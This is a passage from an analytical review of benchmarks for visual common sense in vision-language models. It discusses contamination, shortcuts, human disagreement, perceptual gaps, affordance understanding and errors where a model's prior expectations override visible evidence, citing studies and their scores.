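4. The answer key or gold standard represents what people in general know.
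5. The test covers enough of everyday life for success to carry over to other scenes.

The conclusion is that the model has the common sense that people have. Even if all five premises hold, this only concerns what the model knows and can apply. The model might still reach its answers differently from people, and the spatial dependence errors suggest that it sometimes does. A household robot wouldn't need to reach its answers the way people do, as long as it still noticed the hot pan when something blocked part of its view.

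#### Contamination

A test is contaminated when its material has entered a model's training data. VCR is at obvious risk because its scenes come from films, partly through YouTube clips, and the dataset has been public for years. Developers also train on it deliberately. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Constraint-Anchored Reasoning Traces*, used it as one of three sources for 218,000 training examples and as one of five tests. This is legitimate if they use only the parts meant for training, because Zellers and colleagues divided VCR by film to keep the same questions and answers from appearing in both the training and test data. But a model can still learn what VCR questions are like. The lack of such training may partly explain why GPT-4, given only four examples, scored 15 points lower in 2023 than MerlotReserve-Large had in 2021.

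Because their film stills might have been in the training data, Murlidaran and Eckstein collected another 100 images of complex social behaviour that nobody had posted online when the models came out. The five newer models again came close to people, and OFA, the one older model, again did much worse. Memorised images are therefore a poor explanation for the newer models' improvement in describing scenes.

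New images can also reveal weaknesses that older tests miss. *What's in Common?* (Ross, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) introduces Common-O, a test made from new photographs and computer-generated scenes. A model gets two scenes with three to seven objects each and has to pick from a list exactly the objects that appear in both. Models did well when asked whether a certain object was in a single image. On the two-scene task, the best model, GPT-4o, got only 35% right, and no model got more than about 1% right when the scenes had 8 to 16 objects.

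Those numbers come from strict scoring, in which an answer with one object too many counts as entirely wrong, and GPT-4o is now an old model. There is no proper human baseline, only a check in which four of the researchers labelled 100 examples and agreed 84% of the time. Models more often named absent objects when the scenes contained similar things, and Ross and colleagues suspect that the models were relying on which objects had appeared together in training. Tests with counterintuitive images, which show something unusual, examine this reliance more directly.

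#### Shortcuts

A model can also do well on new material in a way the test's makers didn't intend. BERT, which was given no images, chose the right VCR answer 54% of the time and the right justification 64.5% of the time. R2C had the images and did only about three points better on justifications. BERT fell to near chance when it received the options without the question, so the recycled wrong options had worked as planned. But the wording of the question and options together still revealed a lot about which option was right. The organisers acknowledge on the leaderboard that the justifications leak information about the correct answer, and they require systems to choose the answer first.

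*Causal Debiasing for Visual Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes a version of VCR designed to differ from the training data, and a method to reduce models' dependence on biases in that data. On the ordinary VCR questions, the method lowered one model's score for both choices from 53.3% to 52.2%. Biases may have raised that model's score slightly, though a one-point drop could have other causes.

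It is not always clear what counts as a shortcut. *Chimera* (2025), which tests how VLMs read diagrams, lists three: remembering the image, using superficial patterns in the wording, and recalling background knowledge instead of looking at the diagram. But in a test of common sense, recalling background knowledge is part of the task. Someone told that one restaurant guest is pointing at another can make a fair guess at the reason without seeing the picture. The guess becomes a problem when the picture contradicts it and the model gives it anyway. A high score on ordinary scenes can't rule this out, because the usual guess is right in most of them.

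#### People's disagreement

Using an answer key to test common sense assumes that people largely agree on what it is. Whiting and Watts (2024), in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, tested that assumption with 4,407 statements and 2,046 people. Each person judged 50 statements, saying whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most others would. Whiting and Watts used a model to fill in the judgements that people had not made, then looked for groups of people who all agreed on the same set of statements. *commonsensicality a novel approach to thinking about common sense and measuring it*, an account from their laboratory, CSSLab, reports that most of these groups contained either few people or few statements.

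Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, put the same questions to 35 language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. They gave each model two scores. *Consensus* is how often its own opinion matches that of the human majority, and *awareness* is how often it correctly predicts the majority's opinion. They combined the two:

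$$\text{commonsensicality}=\sqrt{\text{consensus}\times\text{awareness}}$$

A model's consensus and awareness can differ on the same statement. Of 21 people who judged the saying "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 agreed with it. Claude 3 Opus disagreed, which lowered its consensus, but it correctly predicted that most people would agree, which raised its awareness.

Nguyen and colleagues ranked each model against people by comparing it with every participant on the 50 statements that participant had judged. Twenty-five of the 35 models scored below the human median. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of the participants, and Claude 3 Opus scored higher than about a third. Many of these models do very well on commonsense tests with answer keys, but Nguyen and colleagues argue that those high scores show similarity to the people who wrote the key. They cite audits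 in which new annotators contradicted up to a quarter of a test's labels.

They also estimated how consistent people are as a group by repeatedly splitting the participants into two random halves and correlating the two halves' scores for how commonsensical each statement was. The correlation averaged 0.60. The best model reached a correlation of 0.43 with people when they treated its probabilities for "yes" and "no" as the opinions of an imaginary population. The figure of 0.60 probably understates human agreement, because an average statement had only 23 raters, or about a dozen per half, and groups that small would differ by chance alone.

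This is a serious problem for the premise about answer keys, but much more so for some subjects than others. The statements include sayings and opinions about love and politics. People agreed more on facts than on opinions, and more on the physical world than on social life. Nearly everyone would agree that milk spoils in the warm, but people will differ on whether "tidy up" includes throwing away an open carton. An answer key is reasonable for physical facts, but social scenes may have no single right answer, so a fairer baseline for them is a range of human answers like the one Murlidaran and Eckstein used.

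None of these studies settles the last premise. Describing a still from a film takes general knowledge about people, but a model can do it without tracing a kettle's cable through the clutter on a counter. Murlidaran and Eckstein themselves warn against concluding that VLMs have reached human level on all perceptual tasks.

### Seeing too little or knowing too little

Neither matching people's scores nor falling short of them proves whether a model has common sense. For example, a model may put away a hot pan because it doesn't know that metal holds heat, or because it overlooked the small flame underneath. Extra facts about metal would help only in the first case.

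*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports a very large gap on tasks that need almost no everyday knowledge. Its test, ActiveVision, has 17 kinds of task with five images each. The tasks include counting separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph, following a tangled rope and listing the labels along it, and finding all the pieces of fabric that match a template. People solve these by looking back and forth between parts of the image. The positions and shapes are so irregular that a short description in words would lose the information needed for the answer.

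A program generated the geometry of each image, so the correct answer was known exactly, and an image generator then turned the drawing into something like a photograph. Three people solved 96.1% of the 85 items on average and took about half a minute for each. That also shows that the image generator can't have spoiled many of the answers. The models did far worse:

| Model | Without tools | As a coding agent |
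|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 37.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.2% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.9% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.7% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% | 50.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4% | 24.7% |

These scores are from July 2026, and newer models may well do better. GPT-5.5 got nothing right on 11 of the 17 tasks. When Zhang and colleagues ran it without the images, it solved 2 of the 85 items, the same number as with the images and its reasoning turned off. Raising the reasoning effort to the maximum increased the score from 2.4% to 10.6% and made each item almost a hundred times more expensive.

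The pattern of the models' mistakes has little to do with knowledge. The models missed a larger share of items when there were more to count. When following a line, they usually lost it within the first one or two steps. When asked for differences between two panels, in some runs they answered "none" almost every time.

The coding agents could write and run their own image-processing programs, which helped most on tasks that mainly required cropping and measuring. But the programs often failed on realistic textures, and the agents didn't detect the errors. In one maze, a program misclassified a shadowed hedge as a path, and the agent accepted the route through it, a mistake a person would have seen by looking at the picture.

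ActiveVision therefore shows a perceptual gap, at least for the models of mid-2026, but does not test whether they know where mugs are kept. This result is consistent with their good descriptions of film stills, because describing a scene in one sentence requires only the main people and objects and a sensible guess about what they are doing, while an exact count requires finding every item. Since the test has only 85 partly artificial images, the precise percentages matter less than the size of the difference.

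Researchers can separate gaps in perception from gaps in knowledge by changing one part of the task at a time. Ross and colleagues first asked models about single images and found that they could recognise objects that they later failed to compare across scenes. Murlidaran and Eckstein tested whether a model could see an object it had not mentioned. Researchers can also replace the picture with a written description. If a model fails with the picture but succeeds with the description, it had the knowledge but missed something in the image. If it fails with both, the problem is in its knowledge or how it uses that knowledge.

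*Can you SPLICE it together?* (2025) reports a comparison of this kind with videos. All the models did much worse than people, and the gap was widest when the models had no human-written descriptions. The models also did better on videos that mainly required reasoning about causes and time than on those that depended on context or space. Much of the gap seems to come from difficulty getting information out of the video. The exact share is hard to determine because a written description also gives the model the benefit of the writer's common sense. Someone who writes "the pan is still on the flame and nobody is in the kitchen" has already picked out the two facts that matter.

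## Knowing what can be done in a scene

Most of the tests so far cover what is in a scene or what is happening there. Someone acting in the kitchen also has to know whether the stool by the window will hold them and whether they can get past the open dishwasher to the stove. Both are questions about affordances, a term the psychologist James J. Gibson coined in 1966. In his best-known definition, from 1979, the affordances of an environment are what it offers an animal, whether good or bad.

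An affordance depends on both the place and the agent. In one of Gibson's examples, a surface affords sitting if it is level, flat, rigid and about knee-high for the agent, so a toddler would have to climb a stool that suits an adult. Similarly, a slim adult can walk through the gap beside the dishwasher, but a wheelchair won't fit.

Gibson also claimed that people perceive affordances directly, by moving around and picking up what stays constant as the view changes. In his view, people can see that they could sit on a stool without first recognising it as a stool and remembering what stools are for. If he was right, much of this knowledge was never a set of facts that someone could write down, and a model that learns from photographs and captions lacks the experience it comes from. The strong form of the claim is still controversial, but it predicts that VLMs will have particular trouble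 with questions about what someone could do in a scene.

### A distance calibrated on people

In *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text*, Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues (2026) compared VLMs with people on such questions and others. They used 40 unreleased photographs of real places, so the models could not have seen them in training. For each photograph, they set 15 tasks in five groups: general knowledge, affordances, sensory experience, feelings, and what might happen next. In one affordance task, participants had to imagine telling a blind person beside them how to walk through the scene, and another was about sitting.

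The answers came from 2,043 people recruited online, mostly in the United States, and from 18 VLMs in six families (Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT, Llama and Mistral). The models received three sets of prompts: the instructions given to people, prompts written by VLMs, and custom prompts optimised with GPT-4o.

Many of these tasks have no right answer, so Rosenberg and colleagues measured how much a model's answers resemble people's. They turned each answer into a vector and compared the vectors using cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity from the previous section. They repeated this with three text-encoding models so that the results wouldn't depend on a single model.

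A raw distance says little, because people's answers also differ from one another. Human-calibrated cosine distance (HCD) therefore places it between two human reference points:

$$\text{HCD}=\frac{d_{HM}-LB}{UB-LB}$$

- *d*HM is the median distance between the model's and people's answers for the same photograph and task.
- *LB*, the lower bound, is the normal distance among people. The researchers left out one person, averaged the vectors of the others, measured how far the left-out answer was from that average, and repeated this for everyone.
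- *UB*, the upper bound, is the distance between answers about different photographs. They measured how far people's answers about one photograph were from the average answer for each of the others, and took the value that 95% of these distances stayed below.

Subtracting *LB* and dividing by *UB* − *LB* scales HCD so that 0 means the model's answer is as close to people's answers as those are to one another, and 1 means it is as far from them as an answer about a very different photograph would be. HCD can exceed 1 if the model's answer is even further away.

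Suppose, using invented numbers, that *LB* is 0.30 and *UB* is 0.80 for the question of where to sit in the kitchen. If the model's distance from people is 0.40, its HCD is (0.40 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.20, a fifth of the way from normal disagreement to a description of somewhere else. A distance of 0.85 gives 1.10. A distance of 0.25 gives −0.10, so the model is closer to the average human answer than a typical person is. This can happen when a model gives the most ordinary answer while people vary around it.

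The HCD also depends on the upper bound. If people said much the same thing about many kitchens, *UB* might be only 0.50, and the same distance of 0.40 would give an HCD of 0.50 instead of 0.20. In the experiment, people's answers clustered by task and not by photograph, so some of the difference between the task groups could come from the scale.

### The affordance gap

Given the same instructions as people, the models had an estimated HCD of 0.18 on general knowledge, which is close to people but reliably above zero. They did worst on affordance tasks, where their HCD was 0.178 higher than the average of the other four groups (standard error 0.047). They were also weak on sensory tasks, where their HCD was 0.16 higher than on general knowledge.

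| Task group | Fall in HCD with custom prompts | Trend towards people in newer models | HCD above 1 | HCD below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | None detected | −0.005 | 1.2% | 14.0% |
| Affordances | None detected | 0.02 | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| Sensory experience | 0.27 | 0.043 | 8.6% | 37.4% |
| Feelings | 0.23 | 0.039 | 4.9% | 40.7% |
| What happens next | 0.18 | 0.028 | 0.2% | 54.7% |

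Better prompts helped with sensory experience, feelings and predictions, so the models had abilities there that the plain instructions hadn't brought out. The researchers detected no difference between the three sets of prompts for affordances or general knowledge, though the models had less room to improve on general knowledge.

Rosenberg and colleagues also found that answers about affordances did not reliably improve in newer models. The table gives the trends per standard deviation of model age. For affordances, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.002 to 0.06. It barely includes zero and overlaps heavily with the intervals for the two groups that did improve reliably. The data are therefore compatible with either no progress or progress as fast as that for feelings. The uncertainty is probably larger than the interval suggests, because all the trends rest on the release dates of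 only 18 models and the analysis doesn't include a separate term for each model's general level.

The paper's closing discussion also states that the gap does not shrink with model scale. But the experiments didn't vary size separately, and release date is a poor stand-in for it because developers also release small models. The models averaged about 14 months old at the time of the analysis, and the paper dates from March 2026, so it has no results for models such as GPT-6 Astra.

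HCD varied widely between model families. DeepSeek models had an HCD 0.44 higher than Claude models, a difference more than twice the affordance gap. Gemini models had an HCD 0.12 lower than Claude models, which means they were closer to people.

It is unclear whether custom prompts made extreme failures, those with an HCD above 1, more or less common. The text says they became more common, but the coefficient it gives is negative (−1.87), which would indicate a decrease, and the next lines say that prompting can prevent some of these failures. Resolving this would require checking the raw data.

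These results are compatible with the finding that newer VLMs describe film stills about as well as the best human describers. That comparison tested descriptions of what was happening in a picture, and Rosenberg and colleagues also found the models fairly close to people on general knowledge. A model can describe a church very well and still give odd directions for walking to the altar. The decade study also included newer models and limited them to one sentence, whereas the models here averaged 56 words and people averaged 14. The extra length may explain some of the gap between models and people that remains even on general knowledge.

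Scene descriptions may also differ in ways that an overall similarity score does not capture. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) uses altered versions of scenes to find which object matters most to a description. Two groups of people agreed on that object in 73% of scenes, while 19 models matched people in 57% to 65%.

### Six possible explanations

The models' answers were wordier, more repetitive and more cheerful than people's on all tasks, and these differences were no larger for affordances than for other tasks. Rosenberg and colleagues then tested six explanations, starting with the most superficial.

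The affordance prompts were no longer than the others, so a lack of room for the answer is unlikely to explain the results, even for models that can only take in a short text. To check whether the models were less sure of themselves on these tasks, the researchers counted 32 hedging words, such as "maybe" and "seems". They found that models hedged more than people overall, but not especially on affordances.

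The third explanation was that models know affordances only as stock associations, such as chairs with sitting, and so give generic answers. Rosenberg and colleagues expected this to produce many negative HCDs, and they rejected the explanation because affordances had few. But this doesn't rule it out, because a negative HCD only identifies generic answers that are close to the human average. A model that always recommended "any available seating" would be just as generic, but its HCD would be high if people don't talk like that.

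The fourth was that the visual encoder, the part that turns the picture into vectors, loses the layout of the space. One of the researchers described each scene in writing, with positions and distances, such as an altar about 25 metres away and up two shallow stairs. Six models, the latest from each family, then did the walking and sitting tasks from the text instead of the photograph. Their average HCD rose from 0.16 to 0.22. The walking answers hardly changed, and the sitting answers became less like people's.

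To check that the descriptions contained enough information, the researchers gave them to 800 people. Compared with answers from the photographs, their answers had an HCD of 0.04 for sitting and 0.18 for walking. Something that people use when they give directions was missing from the descriptions, so the sitting task is the cleaner comparison. In that task, people did nearly as well without the picture and the models did worse. A lack of spatial information is therefore unlikely to be the whole problem.

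The models' starting value in this experiment was 0.16, while the estimates from the first experiment imply about 0.35 for affordance tasks with the same instructions. The difference suggests that newer models may give better affordance answers, but it doesn't prove this, because the two figures cover different models and tasks.

Fifth, models may not answer as if they were in the scene. The researchers added a sentence to the instructions saying that the reader is standing at the camera's position, facing into the scene. This lowered the HCD by 0.007 on average, a statistically significant change (*p* = 0.04). But that is only about a twenty-fifth of the affordance gap, far too little to explain it. Rosenberg and colleagues report that results improved more for sitting than for walking, so the average may hide a useful effect on one task.

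Their own material also gives a reason to doubt this explanation. The written description of the church addresses the reader directly and gives them a viewpoint ("You are near the front of an elaborate church"), but the models didn't benefit from it.

### What captions leave out

The last explanation applies Grice's maxim to the training data. People see at a glance where they can sit, so they have no reason to mention it in a caption. Rosenberg and colleagues compared two collections of 12 million captioned images each, Conceptual 12M from the general web and RedCaps from Reddit, with WikiHow, a website of instructions for everyday tasks.

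They first counted two sets of words: 40 related to affordances, such as "path" or "use", and 40 for feelings that are about equally common in ordinary English. If captions mentioned both subjects equally, half of the matches would be words for feelings. The share was 52% in Conceptual 12M and 56% in RedCaps, compared with 36% in WikiHow. Captions therefore use affordance words slightly less often than words for feelings, but the researchers consider the difference too small to explain the gap.

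A program that analyses grammar then recorded six features of the sentences containing these words, including commands, expressions of possibility such as "can sit", and phrases of purpose such as "for walking". Most of the features differed little between captions and WikiHow, and captions even had more spatial phrases such as "path through the forest". The exception was the second person ("you" and "your"), which was about 90 percentage points more common in WikiHow than in either caption collection. Captions that mention a path hardly ever add that you can walk on it.

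It is unclear how much this matters for the models. Instructions address the reader and captions don't, so any comparison of the two would find a large difference in the use of "you". A VLM's language model was also trained on a great deal of text that does address the reader, though it may have lacked such text paired with pictures. Testing whether that causes the gap would require training a model on captions that describe what the viewer can do, which Rosenberg and colleagues suggest as future work.

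### Likeness to people and correct action

All of these experiments measure whether a model answers as people do, but an answer can differ from people's and still be right. If most participants would sit in the front pew and a model suggests the steps to the altar, its HCD goes up, although the steps will hold a person just as well. The participants were mostly American, and people from countries where sitting on the floor is common might have answered differently, which would have changed the model's score.

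*Context-Dependent Affordance Reports in Vision-Language Models* (Farzulla, 2026) makes a related distinction between an affordance and an "affordance report", a sentence about a possible use. In one example, a model told to answer as a security professional described a dining table as a barrier. Comparing texts can show that this description differs from "a place to eat", but not whether the table would stop anybody. Farzulla also warns against converting scores from such comparisons into shares of meaning, since a cosine of 0.5 does not mean that two texts share half their meaning. By the same reasoning, the 0.178 in Rosenberg and colleagues' results does not mean that models understand affordances 18% less well.

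Tests that score the action itself avoid this problem. In *Part Grounding, Not Action Knowledge* (2026), Sattigeri showed eight models pictures of 19 objects with moving parts, such as a camera with a button or a fridge with a door, and asked what motion a robot should apply. Pushing was correct for eight objects, but the models chose it only once in their 64 answers about those objects. No model reached the 53% accuracy that always answering "pull" would have achieved.

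The models had learned that buttons need pushing, but the question was vague, so they sensibly explained how to pick up the camera. When Sattigeri named the part in the prompt, accuracy rose from 16–47% to 68–95%, and the models identified nearly all the pushing cases.

A follow-up with three OpenAI models weakens this result as evidence of scene understanding. In *GroundBench* (2026), Sattigeri separated the name of the part from its location. With the location alone, the models did no better than the constant answer "pull". With the name alone, they got 68% to 74% right. When Sattigeri also removed the picture, GPT-5 improved from 13 to 17 correct answers out of 19. A model can work out the action from names such as "slider_button" without seeing anything. GPT-4o mini did worse without pictures, so not every model worked this way, and 19 objects are too few for exact comparisons. But even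 a test with correct actions can measure associations between words.

### When the body changes

Gibson's theory suggests a more demanding test, in which the scene stays the same and the body changes. *EgoPathBench* (Zhao, Chen and Yang, 2026) does this with views of scanned rooms. Each picture is marked with numbered points, and the model has to list those where someone could walk or order points into a route to a target. A program checks the answer against the room's three-dimensional geometry, so any route that works counts as correct. Some tasks treat the traveller as a point without width, and others specify a robot 60 centimetres across.

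GPT-6 Astra, the best of ten models, matched people at judging which individual points were walkable. It found a complete route in 41.7% of cases for the widthless traveller, but in only 10.0% for the robot with the same views and targets. None of the other nine models reached 3% for the robot. A wider body leaves fewer valid routes, so even random guesses would succeed less often. But when Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about the separate steps of its own routes, most of its plans failed even where it judged those steps correctly. It seems to have much of the necessary knowledge about single places but fail to apply it when planning a whole route.

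People also make mistakes when judging what can be done in a scene. *CapNav* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used video tours of 45 indoor spaces to ask whether an adult without motor disabilities, a wheelchair user and three types of robot could each get from one place to another, and by which route. The combined score covers whether the trip is possible, whether the route exists, whether the traveller could pass along it, and the reason given if not. Four people averaged 0.61 out of 1, compared with 0.29 for a random walk.

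That human baseline is rather shaky, since each person did 20 tasks and individual scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.75. It still suggests that having a body isn't enough to know where a different body can go. The 13 models that Su and colleagues tested in November 2025 had particular trouble with narrow passages and tight turns. *VLAN* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness. In its 1,000 scenes, VLMs often failed to adjust the path, or their view of which obstacles mattered, to the user's body.

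In *HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026), VLMs control a simulated human body that has to find a bed, couch or toilet in a house, go to it and sit on it. The model sees through the body's eyes and twice a second picks a basic movement, such as walking a short distance, turning by some angle or sitting down at a certain height. Separate software carries out the movement and keeps the body from falling over, so failures come mostly from the model's choices.

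Gemini 3.1, the best of nine models, managed this in 16.8% of attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3.4%. Across all episodes, including those with other targets, Gemini 3.1 found the object 64.9% of the time and reached it 42.4% of the time, counting only cases in which it also recognised its success. Models usually detected the target when it was in view, but they failed to track where their own body was and whether it had arrived or bumped into something. The results also depend on the surrounding software. In a smaller run with another model, removing a step that double-checked each movement cut the arrival rate from 27% to 2%.

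Models do fairly well on questions that are mainly about an object's purpose, so these failures don't look like ignorance of what couches are for. *From Where Things Are to What They Are For* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests models with multiple-choice questions about videos of indoor spaces, such as which remote control belongs to which television. GPT-5.4 got 76% of these right with its reasoning effort set to high and 66% without that setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 73%, and guessing would give 25%. On questions about operating or repairing a device, access to web search raised GPT-5's accuracy by up to eight percentage points. Outside knowledge can help here because the missing information is a fact, such as what a button on a particular machine does, but it can't supply the distance between a model's own hips and the couch.

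### A body or better data

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that learning from pictures and text is insufficient for understanding affordances, and they discuss two possible reasons. One, following Gibson, is that this understanding has to come from moving through three-dimensional space. The other is that text could convey it, but people leave it out. A model without a body that trains on pictures with more explicit text should improve a great deal if the problem is unstated knowledge, but reach a limit if the problem is the lack of a body.

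*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* provides some evidence from other information that captions omit, namely spatial relations, counting, negation and the order of events. When annotators captioned 100 photographs with standard instructions, two captions contained a real negation and two mentioned what came before or after. When the instructions asked for such information, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. People can therefore put this knowledge into words when asked.

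Training on more explicit data also helped, though only a little. An older model, LLaVA-1.5, was trained on about 26,000 further examples. When 39% of them involved counting, its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. More captions alone did not help with spatial relations. OpenCLIP models, whatever their size, learn to match images with captions from the web, and they stayed near the 25% expected from guessing on a test of "on", "under", "left of" and "right of". Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 98.5% on the same test, although it has no body. Its training data aren't public, so nobody outside Google can say what made the difference.

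These skills are simpler than affordances, because whether one object is left of another in a photograph doesn't depend on a person's width. In a closer test, Zhao and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 31,852 questions about pictures of rooms, with written reasoning and correct answers. Its overall score on their benchmark rose from 3.9 to 38.9, slightly above GPT-6 Astra's 35.6. Its success rate at moving through simulated rooms rose by 20 percentage points, and it also improved on three spatial tests by other researchers. *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) also reports better accuracy at finding new uses for tools after training that focused on affordances.

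Zhao and colleagues' model learned from pictures and text alone, and it improved at judging where a body of a given size can go. The general claim that pictures and text are insufficient is therefore too strong. Rosenberg and colleagues' results support a narrower claim, that the models they tested had not learned from their training data to talk about affordances as people do. Zhao and colleagues' result also has limits, because its score of 38.9 leaves most of the problem unsolved and the practice questions had the same format as the test.

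The embodiment explanation is still somewhat persuasive because of where the training answers came from. A program calculated whether a robot 60 centimetres wide would fit past the table, rather than an annotator judging it from a photograph. The program used three-dimensional scans that someone had made by carrying a camera through the rooms.

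## When expectation overrides what is visible

A vision-language model can fail by relying on common sense over visible evidence. This is the opposite of misjudging the gap beside a table, where the model lacks some knowledge or fails to apply it. Suppose someone shows a model a picture of a black banana and asks what colour it is. A model that answers "yellow" gives the usual colour of bananas instead of the one in the picture. A model that had never learned the usual colour could still answer "black", although it couldn't infer from the colour that the banana is overripe.

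A few facts about fruit would help the first model, but the second already has the fact that bananas are yellow, and supplying it again could make its answers worse.

Two tests from 2023 used pictures in which the expected answer differs from the visible one, because ordinary test pictures can't reveal the second failure. WHOOPS!, by Bitton-Guetta and colleagues, consists of pictures that designers made with image generators to violate common sense. ROME, by Zhou and colleagues, tests whether VLMs can correctly interpret counter-intuitive content.

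### How a strong prior outweighs a weak image

A prior is what a model expects before it takes the present image into account. Bayes' rule describes how an ideal observer would combine it with the image:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{black}\mid\text{image})}{P(\text{yellow}\mid\text{image})}=\log\frac{P(\text{image}\mid\text{black})}{P(\text{image}\mid\text{yellow})}+\log\frac{P(\text{black})}{P(\text{yellow})}$$

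The left side is how strongly the observer favours "black" after looking. The first term on the right is the evidence, which measures how much better a black banana would explain the image than a yellow one. The last term is the prior. Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the odds.

If an observer expects yellow by 50 to 1 and a clear picture favours black by 1,000 to 1, the combined odds are 1,000/50, or 20 to 1 for black (all the numbers here are invented). A dim picture might favour black by only 10 to 1, and the combined odds would then be 50/10, or 5 to 1 for yellow. Yellow is wrong but reasonable, and a person in a dark kitchen might well give the same answer.

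The answer "yellow" is harder to justify when the picture is clear, but a model can still give it if it puts too little weight on the image. If the model halves the logarithm of the evidence, 1,000 to 1 shrinks to about 32 to 1, which the prior of 50 to 1 outweighs.

VLMs behave somewhat like this. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) gave four small models a picture and a text passage that supported different answers, and blurred the picture or replaced words in the text to make them harder to interpret. They measured how far each source alone moved a model's answer, then added these amounts to the prior, weighting pictures and text separately. This sum explained 69% to 86% of the variation in the models' preferences, including for combinations of blur and word replacement that the researchers hadn't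 used to set the weights.

In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) tested whether models follow a picture when it conflicts with their expectations. One of the WHOOPS! pictures they used shows a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, where a model would expect a parrot. They tested each of eleven open models on around 400 such pictures, choosing only those where the model preferred the usual answer without seeing the picture. With the unaltered pictures, the models followed what was visible in 64% to 82% of cases.

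The models relied more on their priors when the picture was blurred or the prior was stronger. The strongest blur, applied at the model's input resolution, lowered the share of picture-based answers by 20 to 48 percentage points, whether the prior was weak or strong. The effects of blur and prior strength added up in log-odds, as in the formula. Clearer pictures also helped three recent commercial models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

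But blur and prior strength together accounted for only 3% to 10% of the variation between individual cases. One likely reason is that blur level is a crude measure of evidence, since the same blur can hide a parrot's beak and leave a banana's colour intact. The Bayesian account is better at predicting the direction in which a change will shift a model's answers than at predicting any single answer.

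### The same question about two pictures

In *CDH-Bench*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) call the failure "commonsense-driven hallucination". Their test has 300 pairs of generated pictures. Each pair has an ordinary picture and a counterfactual one, which resembles the first but contradicts common sense in one respect. The contradiction concerns number in 100 pairs (such as a chicken with six wings), relations in another 100 (mice hunting a cat) and attributes in the rest (a blue banana).

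A model is given one picture at a time and answers the same two questions about both pictures. One is a yes-or-no question. The other is multiple choice, and its four options are the right answer for each picture and two answers that are wrong for both. For the chicken, the options are two, four, six and eight wings.

Chen and colleagues calculate three measures from the share of correct answers on ordinary pictures (*CS-Acc*) and on counterfactual ones (*CF-Acc*):

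$$\text{CFAD}=\text{CS-Acc}-\text{CF-Acc},\qquad \text{RPD}=\frac{\text{CFAD}}{\text{CS-Acc}}$$

$$\text{CCR}=\frac{\text{errors on counterfactual pictures that match the ordinary answer}}{\text{all errors on counterfactual pictures}}$$

The counterfactual accuracy drop (CFAD) is the loss in accuracy in percentage points. Relative prior dependency (RPD) is that loss as a share of the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures. The commonsense collapse rate (CCR) applies to four-option questions. A model that chose at random among the three wrong options would have a CCR of about 33%.

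GPT-5.4 mini, for example, answered 283 of the 300 multiple-choice questions correctly for the ordinary pictures (94.3%) and 160 for the counterfactual ones (53.3%). Its CFAD is 94.3 − 53.3 = 41.0 points, and its RPD is 41.0/94.3, or 43.5%. It chose the ordinary answer in 110 of its 140 errors on counterfactual pictures, so its CCR is 110/140, or 78.6%.

These are the multiple-choice results for all eight models in the main comparison, in percent (CFAD in points):

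| Model | Ordinary | Counterfactual | CFAD | RPD | CCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.0 | 81.7 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 95.6 | 74.4 | 21.2 | 22.2 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.3 | 71.7 | 22.7 | 24.0 | 71.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.3 | 66.0 | 21.3 | 24.4 | 74.5 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 91.7 | 64.7 | 27.0 | 29.5 | 77.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.0 | 64.7 | 29.3 | 31.2 | 85.9 |
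| GPT-5.4 | 94.7 | 58.9 | 35.8 | 37.8 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 94.3 | 53.3 | 41.0 | 43.5 | 78.6 |

All eight models did worse on the counterfactual pictures, where most of their errors were the answer that would normally be correct. The size of the drop varied widely, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 7 points, so even VLMs of early 2026 can avoid a large drop.

The yes-or-no results are harder to interpret. A typical question is whether the chicken has "2 wings and not 6 wings". The right answer is "yes" for the ordinary picture and "no" for the counterfactual one, so a model that always answered "no" would appear unaffected by its priors. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better on the counterfactual pictures here (90.3% against 87.7%), and Chen and colleagues suspect that a cautious bias toward "no" contributed. Some of the multiple-choice questions are also slanted, because they ask what is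 "unusual" about a picture even when nothing is. That hint should help models with the counterfactual pictures, so the drops in the table are, if anything, too small.

Larger models and longer reasoning helped somewhat. In the "Instruct" versions of Qwen3-VL, accuracy on counterfactual pictures rose from 36% at 2 billion parameters to 51% at 32 billion, with both question formats combined. The smallest "Thinking" version, which reasons in words before it answers, reached 53%, and the largest 58%. But reasoning did not reliably change the type of error. At 8 billion parameters, the Thinking model's CCR was 89%, compared with 79% for the Instruct model.

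### Six questions and one score

*Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, November 2026) describes *ContraSense*, a test that covers five kinds of violation. The table shows how often GPT-4.1, the best model tested, passed on each kind.

| Violation | Example | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Context | A small boat in a bathroom | 62.3% |
| Attribute | A black banana | 58.9% |
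| Size or proportion | A cat towering over city buildings | 62.2% |
| Physically impossible | A full glass of water floating in mid-air | 61.6% |
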